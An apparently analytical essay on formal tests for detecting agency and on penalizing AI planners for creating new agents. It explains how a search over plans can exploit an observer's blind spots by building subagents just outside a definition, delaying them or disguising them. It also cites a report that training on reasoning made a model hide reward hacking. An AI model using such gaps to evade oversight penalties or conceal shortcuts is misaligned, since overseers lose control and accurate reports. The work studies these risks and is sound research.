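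The effect of counting a goal's length twice also depends on which speed prior the observer uses. Filan and colleagues show that the original version, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, is equivalent to a weight of 2^-2ℓ / t, up to a constant factor. That version already counts a device's length twice, so doing the same for goals treats the two equally. Under Filan and colleagues' version, the doubling puts agents at a disadvantage. Orseau and colleagues cite both versions, and an observer could reasonably use either, so the verdict could depend on that choice.

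Neither version is practical. Solomonoff's prior cannot be computed exactly. Speed priors are computable, but Filan and colleagues prove that neither theirs nor Schmidhuber's is computable in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. A rule could specify such an observer, but the planner could run it only on very short histories. A usable observer needs a shorter list of explanations, like the gridworld's, and somebody has to choose which explanations to include.

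### Every deterministic system is optimal for something

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) makes precise the idea that we can redescribe any device as an agent. It starts from a system's policy, which specifies how the system would respond to any possible sequence of inputs, and pairs it with an imagined environment that sometimes signals success. The policy is optimal if no other policy has a better chance of at least one success in that environment. The environment represents what an observer takes the system to believe and want, so it does not have to resemble the real world.

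The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment of this kind exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random. The proof's main construction pairs any deterministic policy with an environment that sends the system random inputs. At every step, the chance of success is 3/4 as long as the system has always done exactly what the policy prescribes. After one wrong action, the system enters what the paper calls the doom environment, where success never happens.

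A system that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that makes its first wrong move at step 1 has only a 3/4 chance of succeeding, and one that makes it at step 3 has a 63/64 chance. Every other policy might fail, so the original is the only optimal one. This works only if success at each step is uncertain. If success were guaranteed at step 1, the system's later moves wouldn't matter, and many policies would be equally good.

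Random policies fail because each is a mixture of other policies. The mixture's chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. This can change if the system has limited memory. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember passing the first. The exits all look the same, so the driver has to follow the same rule at each. If the driver leaves at each exit with probability p, the chance of taking the second is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. For drivers without memory, tossing a coin at each exit is the only optimal policy, so acting at random doesn't show that a system has no goal either.

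The theorem covers a thermostat, a triangle that follows walls and a warehouse controller that runs a fixed program. Each is a perfect agent for some combination of beliefs and goals, so among deterministic systems, being optimal for something cannot be what distinguishes the behavior of agents from that of devices. McGregor and colleagues call the result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", and they cite the test by Orseau and colleagues as the kind of approach it challenges.

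This defeats any test that only checks whether a suitable goal exists. The Bayesian test also considers how many bits it takes to specify the goal. In the proof, the imagined environment has to contain a complete copy of the policy. If the policy is a 1,000-bit program, the goal "do what this program does" takes those 1,000 bits plus a few more to turn the program into a goal. Averaging over ε adds another ln(T + 1) nats after T steps. The plain device explanation takes only the 1,000 bits, so an observer who weights goals and devices in the same way will favor it.

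McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their framework identifies which beliefs and goals fit a system's behavior, but it can't yet rank them. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by its fear of the doom environment, and they suspect that a better account will have to include the limits on what agents can compute.

The theorem therefore leaves room for behavioral tests but shows how much work the observer's weights are doing. The gridworld avoids contrived goals because Orseau and colleagues put only four balloons on the list. A universal prior would include the contrived goals and make them expensive. In both cases the behavior alone doesn't determine the verdict. (Researchers who define agency by its causes have a further objection, that a system can be optimal by accident.)

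A single path also leaves out what the system would have done in other circumstances. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* illustrates this with poker, where the best player can lose because of bad cards but would probably have won with different ones. A planner may be able to help because it already has to forecast the behavior of a system that doesn't exist yet, and it can do this for many imagined situations as well as the expected one. But someone has to choose these situations, and the verdict may depend on the choice.

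### Mistakes, false beliefs and newer definitions

So far the observer has assumed that agents plan well and occasionally slip at random, but many mistakes are systematic. Suppose the triangle repeatedly walks past the red balloon and stops two cells beyond it. It might want the balloon but plan badly, or it might want to reach that cell and plan perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't determine how to divide a policy into a planning method and a goal just by observing it, even in many environments. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the observer may still be unable to distinguish the true division from others that are badly wrong about what the agent wants. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational or desirable,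 which observation alone can't supply.

This is less damaging for a penalty than for a system that has to learn what people want. The test adds up the probabilities for all the goals on its list, so it can detect an agent without identifying the agent's goal. The problem returns if the penalty depends on how hard a new agent optimizes, as Yudkowsky wanted. The observer would then have to distinguish a mild optimizer from a determined but incompetent one, which depends on how the observer divides the agent's behavior into planning and goals.

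Newer work has not removed the need for such choices. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as work still to do. In one of its examples, a pizza delivery drone has a harmless goal but puts the pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the destination. Orseau and colleagues' general framework allows for agents with an imperfect model of their environment, but their gridworld agents know the map. An observer who assumed that the drone also had an accurate map would have to conclude that it had made a mistake or wanted to reach the highway.

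Levine compares two ways of defining an agent. Economists usually describe an agent as something that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. Some neuroscientists describe it as something that predicts its observations and acts to make certain predictions come true. In the second view, a goal is a probability distribution over observations. A creature that strongly expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

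The two kinds of goal are closely related, since the logarithm of the probability can serve as a utility. The predictive view adds a value for gaining information and allows for agents that can represent only some beliefs. This may suit real systems better than assuming perfect planning with random slips. But the view doesn't specify which beliefs an observer should allow or how much weight to give each goal, so it would not settle the disagreement between the watcher and the engineer.

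Levine also describes a way to learn more about a system by changing its surroundings. If we connect a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it increases the cooling whenever the temperature drops, which makes the room colder still. A system that still reached its target after many such changes would need some model of what its actions do. The thermostat was a borderline case when the observer only compared the lengths of two descriptions, but it clearly fails this test. The observer still has to decide which connections to change.

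## The causal test: how the choice of variables sets the verdict

Connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner changes the effects of its outputs, and an experimenter can check whether the thermostat adjusts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses its outputs, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

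The definition doesn't consider how useful it is to think about the system's goals, so the verdict no longer depends on how an observer weights different explanations. But the verdict does depend on the list of variables, which somebody has to write before the experiment can start.

### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left the rest of the time. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it.

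If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese either by landing on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives it only a 0.30 chance. The better choice changes if either p or q crosses one half:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
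| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that learns about these changes and switches sides is adapting its policy. A wind-up toy that always goes right does just as well in the first and last rows, but it doesn't adapt in the other two.

Kenton and colleagues describe such experiments with two kinds of variable. The object-level variables D, X and U take new values each time the mouse runs. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

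Suppose the mouse runs the course many times and can learn only from earlier runs. Lifting it onto the left square in one run is an intervention on X. The mouse can't prepare for this, so its rule stays the same. Making the ice more slippery in every run is an intervention on the mechanism of X, and it gives the mouse time to learn. Once the mouse's behavior has settled, the experimenter can work out its new rule by watching many more runs.

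To find out which mechanisms influence which, the experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. For the mouse, this produces arrows from both p and q to the decision rule.

### Telling the goal from the means

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but two more experiments show that it cares about the ice only because of the cheese.

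In the first, the experimenter stops a variable from affecting anything else. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, and the arrow from p disappears. The arrow from q remains, because U already had no effect on anything else.

In the second, the experimenter stops the decision from having any effect. If the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it chooses, its choice can't help it find the cheese, so the mouse stops responding to q.

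An arrow that remains in the first experiment and disappears in the second is a terminal edge. The mouse example has one, from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. The procedure labels the variable at the start of a terminal edge a utility and the one at the end a decision. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them. Here it finds one agent, which chooses D for the sake of U and uses X as a means.

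### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies the right agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, with at least one of each, and no two agents share a group.
- Agents always respond optimally to the experimenter's changes and to each other.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
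- Only decisions have mechanisms that adapt in the way that terminal edges record.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, and the agents can take the change into account.

The second assumption is demanding, since real mice make mistakes. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also report false ones. The abstract of the later journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

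Breaking the first assumption can change the number of agents the procedure identifies. In one example, a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, though only the human observes the preferences behind it. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In another, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, so the first agent can gain only by influencing the second agent's decision. The procedure misclassifies the first agent's choice as an ordinary event. An observer who relied on this procedure would not penalize an AI system for creating an agent that worked entirely through others.

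### A rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues interpret the agents-and-devices test as checking whether a goal compresses a system's behavior, and they have two objections to it. First, a system with very few possible actions leaves nothing to compress. If the mouse chooses once between left and right, that choice is already only one bit long. Second, the test uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify a system as an agent when its behavior fits a goal by chance. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

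The first objection holds for a single choice, but the fix comes mostly from the experiment rather than the new definition. If the experimenter moves the cheese and changes the ice over a hundred runs, the Bayesian test also has a hundred choices to use, and "always go right" will explain them badly.

The rock is a better objection to a test based only on whether a system is optimal for something than to the Bayesian test. The Bayesian test can handle it, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short a description as "it wants to stop the water." A harder case is a huge table of moves that, purely by accident, matches the best play in some game. Describing the table as a device would take many bits and describing its apparent goal only a few, so the Bayesian test would probably classify it as an agent. The causal test would not, because the table would stay the same if the rules of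 the game changed.

But the same reasoning applies to AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues gave as an example of something easier to describe by its goal. Once trained, the network is also a fixed function and wouldn't adapt to new rules, though it plays go equally well whichever test the observer uses.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. A thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy learned by trial and error is usually frozen once training ends, so it generally doesn't count as an agent. But training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process does count as one.

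They see it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, and they say that anyone looking for goal-directed behavior will often need to include that process.

This creates a problem for a penalty either way. Suppose a plan installs a finished policy for routing deliveries. An observer who considers only the installed policy finds no agent and applies no penalty. An observer who includes the policy's training finds an agent and applies the penalty λ. But the training may have taken place years before the plan, so it is unclear whether the plan created this agent or only moved part of it. The second observer would also have to penalize installing a thermostat, since a thermostat has designers.

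It isn't always clear what "frozen" means, either. A language model with fixed weights can read a message that a machine's controls are reversed and then operate the machine correctly. Whether the model has adapted depends on how we define its policy, although its weights and behavior are the same either way. If the policy is the whole function from everything the model might read to everything it might do, the policy never changes. If the policy is the way the model operates the machine during this task, it changes as soon as the model reads the message.

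### Who separates policies from mechanisms

Ryan Carey raised this kind of problem in the comments on the forum post that announced the paper, *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022). The definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come with that division. Is a spinal reflex a policy? Does an ant fight because something in it represents a desire to save its queen, and how accurate would that representation have to be? Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

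Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, agreed that the method relies on the division, but pointed to an appendix that derives the division from a repeated game. In the game, a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and receives a payout. Its rule for choosing in the second round depends on what it picked and won in the first. Leaving out the first round's choice and payout turns their influence into a direct arrow in the diagram, from the mechanism that sets the payouts to the program's second-round rule. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives the same kind of diagram as the mouse's, with the choice as a decision and the payout as a utility.

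This answer works well for systems that repeatedly face the same situation, as long as the observer already knows the object-level variables and where each round begins and ends. It helps less when a plan creates an agent to act only once. The planner could simulate many rounds, but somebody would have to decide what varies between them.

As for the reflex, Everitt argued that evolution in another environment would have given people another one. The agency behind it therefore comes from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The same goes for the ant. Everitt was also interested in "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably would not quite qualify. A penalty could use this category to separate a thermostat from a system that can redirect itself,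 but Everitt described these ideas as half-developed.

### Leaving a variable out

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as a mechanism, the observer still chooses which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what thermometer gets built, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. Three people model the same situation with different variables:

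| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In general, if the observer leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables it directly affects as decisions instead. If the observer leaves out a utility, the procedure labels the variables that directly affect it as utilities. None of the three people has made a mistake. The designer chose a blueprint, somebody decided to produce this thermometer, and the blueprint was meant to result in a particular instrument. But an observer who penalized a plan for every decision among the things it builds would penalize it for the thermometer in the second model and not in the first.

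### One agent or two

The number of agents can also change. Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, and that state determines the actual reward.

Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximizing predicted reward and the critic as maximizing the accuracy of its predictions. If the experimenter changes how actions affect the world, the critic changes its predictions. The actor responds only through the critic, so it doesn't adapt if the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed. The procedure finds two agents with different utilities.

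An observer who includes only the action, the state and the reward finds one agent that acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this description accurate too, though less detailed. They reject a third model, which includes all the variables but treats only the critic as an agent, because it would wrongly imply that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. Experiments can therefore rule out some models, but they don't always leave just one.

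This can change which plan wins. Suppose the unrestrained optimizer in the delivery example is an actor-critic system and λ is 10. If an observer counts it as one agent, the plan to commission it drops from 95 points to 85, which still beats the schedule's 80. If the observer counts two agents, the plan drops to 75 and loses. Applying a single penalty whenever any agent is present would avoid this, but a thousand agents would then incur the same penalty as one.

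### Can an agent disappear?

A single fee would only work if observers could at least agree on whether there is an agent. Kenton and colleagues warn that the level of detail in a model may affect whether observers find one. Kenton, posting as zac_kenton, was more optimistic in the forum discussion. Less detailed variables would change the number of agents and the labels, but Kenton expected that they would not change whether agency was present, and noted that there were no results on this yet.

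The question came up because of computing time. The procedure has to test every pair of variables, and for each pair it may have to try every setting of the other variables. Kenton thought that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, but that counts only the pairs. With 20 yes-or-no variables, ruling out a single arrow could take 2^18, or 262,144, settings. An observer with limited computing power will therefore need a simpler model.

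Kenton and colleagues offered a simpler causal model in which an actor-critic system can also count as one agent, but they didn't argue for it. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) provide some of the missing theory using causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one.

Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that anything counts as an agent if its utility is allowed to be the same for every outcome, because then every choice is optimal. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two situations, and they prove that making a model more abstract can't create non-trivial agency. This supports half of Kenton's expectation, since summarizing a model faithfully should not create an agent from parts that contain none.

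The other half fails for some choices of variables. Suppose an observer records only whether the mouse left the middle square and whether it got the cheese. The mouse always leaves, so the first variable never changes, and the observer finds nothing that adapts. The observer misses the agent because that variable combines "left" and "right" into one value. The mistake is easy to see with a mouse, but it may be less obvious which distinctions matter for a system that nobody has built yet.

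An agent can also disappear without any loss of detail. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse that sees where the cheese is before moving. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent when the diagram marks some variables as mechanisms but not when it marks none, even though the two diagrams represent essentially the same causal model.

### The argument that every verdict needs a frame

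Abel and colleagues extend the point beyond causal models in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Each of the four choices in their frame corresponds to a condition an agent must meet: having a boundary, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting its behavior to pursue that goal.

They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick held by a person may belong on either side of the boundary, depending on what the person is doing with it. For a neural network, the boundary could go around all of its layers or only the last few, and the choice can change which policy is optimal.

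For the source of action, they compare a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. The bird seems to be the source of its movement and the wall doesn't. But they follow Kenton and colleagues in claiming that, in a causal model, the answer depends on which variables the model includes.

For goals, they describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which we could interpret as having that goal. For adaptation, they consider a policy that always gives the same output for the same input. It seems to adapt because its output changes when the input changes, but it is also a single function that never changes. The language model with fixed weights is ambiguous in the same way.

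The argument is purely philosophical, as Abel and colleagues say, and they leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a frame for later work. It also doesn't rule out that the verdict is stable for clear cases and varies only for borderline ones. An agent has to meet all the conditions, so a rock that fails at least one of them in every reasonable frame is never an agent, even if it fails different conditions in different frames. A person might likewise pass in every reasonable frame. Abel and colleagues could correctly reply that deciding which frames are reasonable is itself a choice, but this doesn't support their claim that the choice is arbitrary. The experiments on the actor-critic system, for example, gave a good reason to reject one of the models.

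Later work has formalized parts of this picture, with Jørgensen and colleagues addressing the level of detail. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) separates the question of whether there is a level of description at which "actions" are well-defined variables from the question of whether different actions at that level lead to different futures. A system with only one possible action can look active but has no control over what happens. A fixed timetable can look like a series of choices if the observer wrongly treats it as an action.

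### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need mechanism labels and gives a degree instead of a yes or no. The observer starts with a possible decision and a possible goal. For each level of success at that goal, the method constructs the most random policy that achieves it, to assume as little as possible about the system. It then picks the policy that best predicts the system's actual behavior. The score is how much better that policy predicts the behavior than random guessing does, measured in nats.

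Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse sees it and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because always running away is just as unlikely to happen by accident.

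The observer has to supply the possible decisions, the variables the goal may concern and the range of goals to consider, and must be able to try out different policies in the environment. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the variables. If the goal may concern the system's own actions, any policy that never acts at random can get the maximum score. If the observer overlooks what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low, so MacDermott and colleagues don't take a low score as proof that a system has no goal.

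One of their experiments shows how much the range of goals tested can affect the score. An optimal agent in a small gridworld had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. Widening the region from one square to three lowered the agent's score for the official goal from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies could now do well. When the method instead searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behavior, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal explained its behavior better than the official one. With the wider region, a penalty based only on the official goal would have been about half as large as one based on the best-fitting goal.

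The level of detail also affects the size of the penalty. If the observer records a choice between two directions, a perfect mouse scores at most ln 2, or 0.69. If the observer records eight possible headings and only one is best, a perfect mouse scores ln 8, or 2.08. Multiplying these scores by λ would make the penalty three times as large in the second case.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random movement looks as good as deliberate pursuit. The measure handles this case if the goal is simply to reach the black hole, because it scores zero when every choice leads to the same utility. They also ask whether a mouse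 wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. That question matters less for a penalty, which can apply to an agent without identifying its exact goal.

Their example of two mice competing for the same cheese is harder to answer. Each mouse has to predict what the other will do, including whether it is bluffing, whereas the measure treats the rest of the world as something that doesn't reason about the agent. Game theory can represent this mutual prediction, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A plan's new agents would usually act among people and other AI systems, so an observer would have to decide which of these to model as agents and which to treat as part of the environment.

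## How a search over plans exploits what the observer misses

Suppose an observer recognizes 99 out of 100 new agents. If plans were chosen at random, only one in a hundred of the agents they created would escape the penalty. But a planner chooses the plan with the best score, and a plan that creates an agent scores better if the observer fails to notice the agent. The planner may therefore build exactly the one agent in a hundred that the observer misses.

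### Why the winning plan tends to be an underrated one

Let A be the amount of agency that the designers wanted to penalize, and let e be the amount that the observer overlooks. The observer then reports A − e, and the penalty formula becomes:

S(plan) = U(plan) − λ · A(plan) + λ · e(plan)

The first two terms on the right are the score the designers wanted. The third is a bonus for any agency the observer overlooks. Anything that maximizes S will favor plans with a large bonus, just as it favors plans that are good for the task. It can do this without having a concept of the observer or aiming to deceive it.

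In the delivery example, drawing up a schedule is worth 80 points. Commissioning an unrestrained optimizer is worth 95 points before the penalty and 75 after the full penalty of 20. Suppose the observer is right on average but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 units of agency, or 2 points. The planner considers many versions of the commissioning plan, with different suppliers and programming languages, and the observer makes an independent error about each. A version beats the schedule if the observer underestimates the optimizer's agency by more than a quarter.

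| Versions considered | Average score of the best-scoring version | Chance that at least one beats the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 78.1 | 6% |
| 100 | 80.0 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 81.5 | 99.8% |

The observer is equally accurate in every row. The planner has simply considered more plans.

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule that when candidates are equally good, the one with the largest error wins, and the average overestimate grows with the number of candidates. The overestimate is smaller when the candidates differ in quality, because quality then accounts for more of the winner's lead. If three quarters of the variance in scores reflects true quality, the overestimate is half what it would be for equally good candidates.

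A satisficer, which accepts any plan that scores above a threshold, doesn't avoid the problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the ones that seem to help. In its example, a candidate whose true value is one standard deviation below the threshold has an average error of 1.53 standard deviations when it passes. A satisficer with a threshold of 77 points would accept a given version of the commissioning plan about 16% of the time, and when it did, the observer would have overlooked about 0.15 of an agent on average.

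The designers could respond by raising λ. The commissioning plan beats the schedule when 95 − λ(1 − e) is more than 80, or when e is more than 1 − 15/λ. With a λ of 20, the observer only has to miss just over a quarter of the agent. With a λ of 60, it has to miss more than three quarters, which will almost never happen with random errors of this size. So a high λ is a good defense against random errors, though it also makes the planner less likely to hire anyone.

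Raising λ does not help if the observer misses the agent completely, because when e is 1 the plan still keeps its 95 points. As λ rises, the only agent-creating plans that can still score highest are those that the observer misses almost entirely. These plans form a gap, a set of plans that create what the penalty was meant to prevent but that the observer penalizes little or not at all.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the same pattern for penalties in general. If designers add a penalty to exclude a plan X, the next-best choice may be X′, the most similar plan that doesn't trigger the penalty. Increasing the penalty for X doesn't penalize X′.

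Whether a gap matters also depends on how good the alternatives are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors, optimizing the measure remains useful. As large errors become relatively more common, harder optimization first stops helping and then makes results worse. There is probably a limit to how good a delivery schedule can be. If the best possible schedule is worth 82 points, a planner that keeps searching will run out of better schedules, but an overlooked optimizer will still be worth 95.

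A penalty could therefore work well for a weak planner and fail for a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer of an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information, but that a less capable one can do better than the status quo with the same sort of objective. Garrabrant and Demski note in *Embedded Agency* that adversaries arising from a system's own optimization won't appear until that optimization is powerful enough. So a penalty that passes every test with a small search may still have gaps that only a larger search will find.

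### Building just outside the definition

Armstrong made the same argument about definitions of a subagent in *The subagent problem is really hard*. He asks whether a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate are a subagent. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through the population might turn everybody into a subagent.

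The best definition he had found was that subagents are reactive intelligences that can plan. His example is a meteor heading for Earth. It would normally have a large influence on the future, but a capable agent would divert it, so it would have very little. An observer could therefore look for agents by checking whether large random events have less influence than expected.

Armstrong thought this would fail as soon as anyone used it, because the planner would program its subagents to avoid whatever kind of reactivity the definition specified. If the observer checked for a response to meteors, the subagent could ignore meteors and respond to everything else. If the observer checked for a response within a week, it could wait eight days.

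He also worried about stranger cases. Suppose an alien agent on an asteroid will optimize the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. An observer looking for signs of optimization would then find them when the planner had created nothing, which could completely reverse the definition. The example is far-fetched, but a maximizer would have reason to look for far-fetched arrangements that raised its score.

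In the 2016 post that introduced the robot and the hundred doors, Armstrong argued more generally that an imperfect definition of a subagent gives an AI a reason to create one that falls just outside the definition. If designers try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI would have little influence if it stopped running, the AI has a reason to create powerful subagents that carefully undo their own influence if somebody destroys the AI. While the AI is running, those subagents can do whatever it likes.

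The argument is strongest when an optimizer can avoid meeting the definition and remain almost as useful. Suppose disguising the optimizer makes it d points less useful, so the disguised version scores 95 − d and incurs no penalty. It beats the schedule only if d is less than 15. If the disguise kept the optimizer from responding to anything unexpected, it would manage deliveries poorly, and d might well be more than 15. If the optimizer had to avoid only the responses on the observer's list, d would be close to zero. So the definition can be imperfect, but it has to depend on something the agent needs to do its job. Armstrong's "reactive" was a reasonable attempt at this, but it is hard to write a version that covers more than a list of examples.

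The commenter AlexMennen suspected that stopping a superintelligence from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls that give it no incentive to create them. Armstrong suspected the same but still considered the problem worth a bit of thought.

Something similar can happen during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The model's use of terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) fell by 61%, but the share of these shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Because this result concerns written reasoning, it is only an analogy for agent creation, not evidence of how a planner would respond to an agent-creation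 penalty.

### Where the gaps come from

Some gaps come from prediction errors. In others, the observer forecasts correctly but reaches a different verdict, classifying nothing in the forecast as an agent. The tests for agency are vulnerable to both.

With the Bayesian test, the observer's description of the agent as a device may be too short. Suppose the unrestrained optimizer is a commercial software package whose code is already in the observer's list of devices. The observer can then explain the optimizer in very few bits without mentioning goals, like the engineer who had read the program that moved the triangle. This is a verdict difference, because someone who had never seen the code could predict the same deliveries and still call the software an agent.

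If two optimizers do the job equally well, the one the observer understands better incurs the smaller penalty, so a search over plans would favor it. This has some benefit, since people can check familiar code more easily, but a familiar optimizer isn't necessarily a mild one.

With the causal test, the observer may leave out the process that created the agent. A frozen policy might not count as an agent even if the process that trained it would, so a planner can reduce the penalty by changing only the order of events, training the policy before the period the observer examines and then installing it. This is another verdict difference if the observer knows about the training but doesn't think it counts, and a prediction error if the observer doesn't realize that the plan includes any training.

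The choice of variables creates gaps under either test. If each of Armstrong's thousand pieces of code follows a simple rule but together they plan, an observer with a separate model of each computer may find a thousand devices and no agent. Variables that are too coarse can also merge several agents into one, as with the actor-critic system, and the penalty then depends on how many agents the observer can tell apart. These are verdict differences as long as the observer's forecasts are right for the variables it tracks. If leaving out the messages between the computers also causes the observer to forecast the wrong deliveries, there is a prediction error as well, which is useful because it is a sign that the model has left something out.

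An agent may also appear after the observer's forecast ends. Suppose the forecast covers one year, and the warehouse controller starts launching copies of itself in month 14. An observer who expected the controller to go on moving boxes has made a prediction error, which a longer forecast might correct. But if the rule only counts agents that exist at the end of the first year, the penalty would be zero even if everyone foresaw the copies. A planner would then gain by delaying the agent whenever the delay reduced the plan's value by less than the penalty. If waiting reduced the value of the commissioning plan from 95 to 90, the plan would still score higher than the schedule.

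Other people can create the agent on the planner's behalf. A plan might include publishing a design for an unrestrained delivery optimizer, which some company then builds. This agent wouldn't have existed if the planner had done nothing, so the formula counts it, provided the observer foresees that the company will build it. Predicting people is hard, so most gaps of this kind are probably prediction errors.

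If the planner persuades a person to take over its task, subtracting the baseline leaves no new agency, because the person would have been an agent even if the planner had done nothing. Two observers who agreed about every event and every agent would both assign a penalty of zero. The same is true of Armstrong's idea that spreads through the population. A better observer would not correct this, because the formula counts new agents but not existing agents with new goals.

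Prediction errors eventually show up in the activity logs, but a verdict difference leaves the logs exactly as the observer expected, so nothing prompts anyone to look again. A planner can exploit either kind of gap. If the designers close four gaps out of five, a maximizer chooses the best plan that exploits the fifth.

### How a quantilizer limits the damage

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of its base distribution, is much less sensitive to a small gap. Let ε now stand for the probability that a plan drawn from the base distribution has some bad feature, for example that it creates an agent the observer misses. Once the quantilizer has discarded everything below the top fraction, it divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. In the worst case all the bad plans are among those it keeps, which gives:

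P(the chosen plan is bad) ≤ ε / q

Carey (2019) proves the 1/q limit for a single plan in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, and summing that limit over all the bad plans gives the bound. The bound still holds when a plan straddles the cutoff, because the quantilizer keeps only part of that plan's probability.

The score determines which plans are kept, but it doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound holds even if the score comes from a badly flawed observer. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing from only bad apples.

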